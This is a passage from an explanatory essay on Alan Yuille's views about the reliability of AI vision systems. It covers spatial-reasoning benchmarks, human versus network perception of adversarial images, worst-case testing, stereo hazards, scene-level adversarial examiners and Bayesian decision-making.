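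On an easier benchmark, CV-Bench-3D, their system did no better than the model it was built from. They found that a rule that ignores depth and picks whichever object is nearer in the flat picture gets 80% of that benchmark's distance questions right, but only 34% of the corresponding questions in 3DSRBench. A high score on a spatial test may therefore reflect a shortcut, as when a network identifies a fish from the water around it.

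Newer models have scores on other spatial tests, and these vary a great deal:

- In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), published in July, people scored 87.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%.
- In *SpaceAct* (2026), from October, models solved three-dimensional puzzles by taking actions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of them, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%, while seven other models averaged 26%.
- In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), from November, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about height correctly but only 27% of those about distance. No model exceeded 34% on distance.

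Results on one test are a poor guide to results on another. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 performed at human level on measurement tasks, but in *Ropedia Xperience 2* the same model got 18% of the distance questions right. At most, these results show that the best models have become very good at some spatial tasks but remain poor at others, and that in mid-2026 people still had a large lead on at least one broad test.

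### Checking the assumption about people

Some images seem to separate people from networks more sharply than they do. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, studied "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. They showed people 48 such images, each with the network's label and a label taken from another image, and asked which one the machine had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For example, most people can see why a machine might label a golden blob "bagel" rather than "pinwheel".

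Zhou and Firestone do not think people spontaneously see a bagel. They argue that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas the network has to choose a label from its list. Part of the apparent difference may therefore come from asking people and machines different questions.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance when choosing from all 48 labels. But two matches out of 48 were enough to qualify, and on average people agreed on only 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all suited the image's superficial features. For example,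 participants saw an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" and could also choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, while the network's confidence stayed above 99%. People can often see how a label relates to an image, but they usually can't predict from the image which label the network will give.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that even image changes too slight to look like anything also affect human judgements.

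Yuille's own work shows that human vision also depends on familiarity. In *Three-dimensional pose discrimination in natural images of humans*, Zhu, Yuille and Kersten (2021) showed people a photograph of a person and two computer-generated bodies seen from a different angle. One body had the same pose as the person, the other had altered joint angles, and participants had to pick the match. They did better with typical poses than with atypical ones. Their performance did not differ significantly between photographs taken from more and less informative viewpoints.

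A rare pose is thus harder for people, just as a rare viewpoint was harder for the sofa detector. But people, unlike the detector, seem to use knowledge of the body's three-dimensional structure to help them. When the researchers ran computer models on the same task, this knowledge mattered most for the atypical poses.

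## What Yuille concludes about the reliability of AI vision

Yuille concludes that a vision system can have an excellent average score and still be dangerous. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, gives figures for his example of the baby in the road. Suppose a test for a driving program has a million ordinary images, in which the car should keep going, and one image with a baby in front of the car. A program that never stops gets 99.9999% right.

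### Average loss and worst-case loss

Decision theory scores a program by its losses. The loss L(W, α(I)) is the cost of giving the answer α(I) to an image I when the true state of the world is W. The risk is the expected loss, which weights each case by its probability:

R(α) = Σ L(W, α(I)) P(W, I)

Nobody knows these probabilities for the real world, so testers estimate the risk by averaging the loss over a sample of images. If every error counts equally, the result is the error rate.

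Suppose a hazard appears in 1 of every 100,000 images. Network A gets 1% of ordinary images wrong but always detects the hazard, while network B gets only 0.5% wrong but always misses it. If all errors count equally, B looks twice as good. But if missing the hazard counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake, B's risk rises to about 0.105, compared with 0.01 for A.

An average can therefore account for rare disasters if the losses are realistic, but that average is hard to estimate. The chance that a random test of 10,000 images contains no example of the hazard is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%, and in that case B scores better however large the loss from the hazard is. Testers would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including the hazard at least once.

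Developers of driverless cars have this problem on a large scale. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the rarity of safety-critical events as a major obstacle to making such cars safe with deep learning. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) say in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that validating safety claims statistically would take billions of miles on real roads, so they built a simulator to test for rare accidents instead. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable with a bar of 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997%. Tech Brew also mentions that Waymo's robotaxis have had difficulty around school buses, which are common, so rare events are only part of the problem.

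Yuille and Liu propose paying attention to the worst case, as in game theory. Worst-case loss is the largest loss on any image in a chosen set, however rare that image is. Calculating it requires no probabilities, but the result depends entirely on the choice of set. Every vision algorithm fails on some image, so if the set contains all possible images, every system gets the worst possible score. Shu and colleagues compromise by searching for the worst viewing conditions for each object, within limits that should leave it recognizable to people, and then averaging over objects.

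### Stress tests for known hazards

Worst-case testing is easiest when researchers already know what causes failures, as they do for stereo vision. A stereo program estimates depth by matching points between two images taken side by side. If a point shifts by a distance d between the images, its depth is z = fB/d, where f is the camera's focal length and B is the distance between the cameras, so a wrong match gives a wrong depth. Shiny surfaces cause wrong matches because they look different from each camera, and blank walls cause them because they have no distinctive points. Glass, fences and plants also cause errors, because glass shows two surfaces in the same place and depth jumps at fences and plants.

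Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *UnrealStereo*, built virtual rooms in which they could vary such hazards separately. For example, they made a television screen shinier step by step and left the rest of the room unchanged. The table shows the percentage of pixels where each of five programs got the shift wrong by more than three pixels. The last two columns count only the affected surfaces.

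| | Real street scenes (KITTI) | Very shiny screen | Glass door |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-CNN | 4.5% | 59.6% | 46.4% |
| CoR | 4.9% | 27.6% | 30.9% |
| SPS-St | 5.1% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| ELAS | 9.3% | 64.5% | 71.4% |
| DispNetC | 10.7% | 81.5% | 86.5% |

MC-CNN, which uses a convolutional network to compare small patches, had the best overall score on KITTI but made twice as many errors as CoR on the shiny screen. CoR pools evidence over larger regions, so a few misleading reflections affect its results less.

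Zhang and colleagues then had annotators mark the hazardous areas in real photographs. On shiny objects indoors, MC-CNN again did worse than CoR (37.2% against 30.5%), but in the KITTI street scenes it made the fewest errors of all five programs on both shiny and transparent areas. The virtual test revealed a weakness that the overall score had hidden, but it did not reliably predict which program would do best in street scenes.

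### Letting an adversary change the scene

Most visual tasks have no short list of known hazards. For these tasks, Yuille and Liu suggest extending adversarial attacks, which usually alter pixels, to changes in the scene itself. The attacker could add an occluder or change an object's material, as long as people would still see the same thing.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, tried this with rendered objects. Their program repeatedly adjusted the scene to lower a network's confidence in the right answer, while keeping the visible change small. Against ResNet-34, a CNN, changing individual pixels succeeded 99.6% of the time. Changing the object's surface angles succeeded 88.4% of the time, changing the lighting 14.2% and changing the material 3.4%. When the program could change all three, it succeeded 94.9% of the time, but it altered the image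 about three times as much as the pixel attack.

The combined figure makes these results look more worrying than they are. The program could tilt the surface separately at every pixel, which gave it nearly as much freedom as changing the pixels directly. Ordinary accidents are more likely to involve a change in lighting, and small lighting changes seldom fooled the better network.

Shu and colleagues allowed much larger changes. Their "adversarial examiner" renders an object, records the network's confidence in the correct name, and uses the result to choose the next viewpoint, distance and lighting. For each of 55 kinds of object, they began with the example the network recognized most confidently. After 500 rounds, ResNet-34's average confidence in the correct name had fallen from 69% to 13%.

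That result came from an examiner that learned by trial and reward. A second examiner, which used a different search method, lowered the same network's confidence only to 46%. A weak examiner can make a network look much safer than it is, so failing to find weaknesses doesn't prove there are none. The test may also be too harsh in places. Barrels and bowls look alike from below, and since no people took the test, they might also have misidentified the objects in some of the worst views.

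More varied training helped. After 200 rounds, a network trained on ten views of each object still had 64% confidence in the correct name, compared with 19% for a network trained on one view. This agrees with Yuille's claim that gaps in the data cause failures, but also shows that filling some of those gaps can make a network more robust.

Yuille also proposes building models whose structure makes it clear where to look for weaknesses. Yuille and Liu compare this to the way engineers test aircraft by systematically identifying weak points. If a program recognizes cars by explicitly finding wheels and windows, a tester can hide the wheels and check whether it still recognizes the car. With an ordinary network, the tester first has to discover what the network relies on.

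### Why medical scans are different

Yuille's doubts about datasets do not extend to medical scans, where context varies little. In his talk from about 2020, he calls detecting pancreatic tumours in CT scans an ideal task for deep networks, provided that doctors have labelled enough scans. He reports that performance was approaching an expert radiologist's. Yuille and Liu add that machines have two advantages, because even experts have seen relatively few scans and they look at flat slices, whereas a network can use the whole three-dimensional scan.

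Worst-case testing is still needed despite this exception, which is only about whether a dataset can be large enough. Yuille and Liu say that worst cases matter in both cancer diagnosis and self-driving cars. Although the pancreas stays in its place, a tumour can have an unusual shape, and another hospital's scanner may produce rather different images.

### What Yuille conceded by 2026

In their February 2026 article, Yuille and Kersten still call human vision the "gold standard" for many tasks, but say machines now outperform it at some. Human vision has limited memory and computing power, and it evolved for survival rather than for tasks such as finding tumours. People also make mistakes that Yuille and Kersten would not expect of a machine, such as failing to notice a gorilla in the room because their attention is elsewhere.

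One way to measure human vision is to compare it with an ideal observer, a calculation that achieves the lowest possible risk on a task. The ideal observer usually beats people, partly because it uses exact information about how the experimenters generated the images, and partly because human vision is suited to natural scenes. Nobody could do this calculation for realistic images, so Yuille and Kersten suggest using trained networks as approximate ideal observers. If people outperform such a network, the network cannot be ideal. The result is harder to interpret when the network outperforms people, because it may be relying on peculiarities of the dataset, much as an ideal observer relies on details of the experiment.

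The largest concession concerns foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data and then used for many tasks. Their developers found several ways around the shortage of labelled images. Some networks learn useful features from unlabelled images. For Segment Anything, which outlines objects, a network proposed labels and people corrected them. Depth Anything, which estimates depth from a single image, learned partly from simulated scenes like those in video games. Yuille and Kersten take these successes as a sign that some tasks have a critical dataset size, beyond which a program works on "almost all real-world images".

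The 2026 article drops the earlier essay's doubt that any dataset could be large enough for those tasks. But it doesn't estimate the critical size, and its examples are fairly basic tasks such as outlining objects and judging depth. They don't include the crowded scenes that had worried Yuille most.

The phrase "almost all" also leaves the problem of rare events unresolved, because a program that worked on 99.999% of images could still miss every case of the invented hazard above. The article does not return to the earlier proposals for worst-case testing.

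Yuille has also become more positive about particular methods. Yuille and Kersten write that transformers, the networks that have largely replaced CNNs, share some of the attractive properties of the grammars he favoured and are simpler to implement. The earlier essay described the results of image-generating networks as disappointing for analysis by synthesis, but the new article calls the latest image generators "very exciting" because, together with game engines, they may make it practical to model how even the most complex images arise. These advances make both his preferred approach and the one he had doubted look more feasible.

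Yuille still objects to opaque systems. He and Kersten say that vision-language models use common-sense knowledge to perform "amazingly well" on a range of tasks, but that they are black boxes, sometimes hallucinate, and fail in ways that are hard to interpret.

### The Bayesian conjecture

Yuille and Kersten report a political concern that AI relies too much on such black boxes, and the argument that responsible AI should be controllable, with understandable failure modes and performance guarantees. They conjecture that this will require Bayesian models that explicitly represent objects, agents and their interactions in three dimensions. The earlier essay also mentioned safety guarantees as a reason to want interpretable models, but its main reason for explicit structure was the very large number of possible images. Yuille's essays and talks, like the 2026 article, concern the reliability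 of vision systems and take no position on wider AI risk or regulation.

An invented example shows the benefit of an explicit Bayesian model. Suppose that a baby is in the road in 1 of 100,000 images, and that a detector responds to 90% of the images with a baby and 0.1% of those without. The first figure is the prior, and the two response rates are the likelihoods. When the detector responds, Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior probability of about 0.9% that a baby is there. A program that always acts on the most probable state of the world would drive on. But if hitting the baby has a loss of 10,000 and stopping for nothing has a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 90 for driving on and about 1 for stopping, so a program that minimizes expected loss would stop.

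A network that had learned the posterior accurately could make the same decision. Keeping the prior and the likelihood separate lets engineers inspect and change each one. Near a playground, they could raise the prior without retraining the detector. Yuille and Kersten cite a 2003 study of edge detection, co-authored by Yuille, in which the Bayesian approach made it easy for a program trained on house interiors to work well on pictures of the countryside. They also argue that when data are scarce, modeling the prior and the likelihood is sometimes easier than learning the posterior directly.

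But a prior can be wrong. If the engineers in the example set theirs a thousand times too low, the expected loss of driving on falls to about 0.09 and the car doesn't stop, even though the arithmetic is as easy to follow as before.

This happens in real systems too. Many stereo programs assume that depth varies smoothly, which Yuille and Kersten treat as a prior. Fences and plants violate this assumption, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests even the best programs got about 42% of the pixels wrong on them. DispNetC, a deep network with no explicit smoothness assumption, got more pixels wrong (63%) but had the smallest average error. In this case the explicit assumption at least helped the testers, who chose their hazards by asking which scenes would violate stereo programs' assumptions.

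Yuille's own compositional networks also performed worse as the number of object categories grew, according to his slides for a talk, *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*. He thinks the likely cause is the assumption that four viewpoints are enough to represent any object, which he calls a good approximation for vehicles but "a terrible one for animals and boats". The networks' explicit structure made it possible to suggest a specific cause and a remedy, but only after they had performed badly.

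The same slides also give evidence that structure helps. Sticking a few small patches on an image fooled advanced deep networks more than 90% of the time, but was about ten times less successful against the compositional networks. Yuille credits their explicit layout of parts and their ability to treat a patch as something that doesn't belong to the object. However, a network that resists one kind of attack may not resist the next. Yuille's group had earlier defended ordinary networks by adding small random changes to each image, and Yuille and Liu acknowledge that other researchers soon found a way to defeat this defence.

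A performance guarantee doesn't always require an interpretable model, either. If a system handles n independent test images without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred thousand such images would support a claim of 99.997% reliability, even for a black box, but only for images from the same source as the test. An explicit model could help engineers judge whether the claim still holds under new conditions, because they can check the model's assumptions against those conditions. Yuille and Kersten do not test whether using an explicit model would make a system safer in practice.
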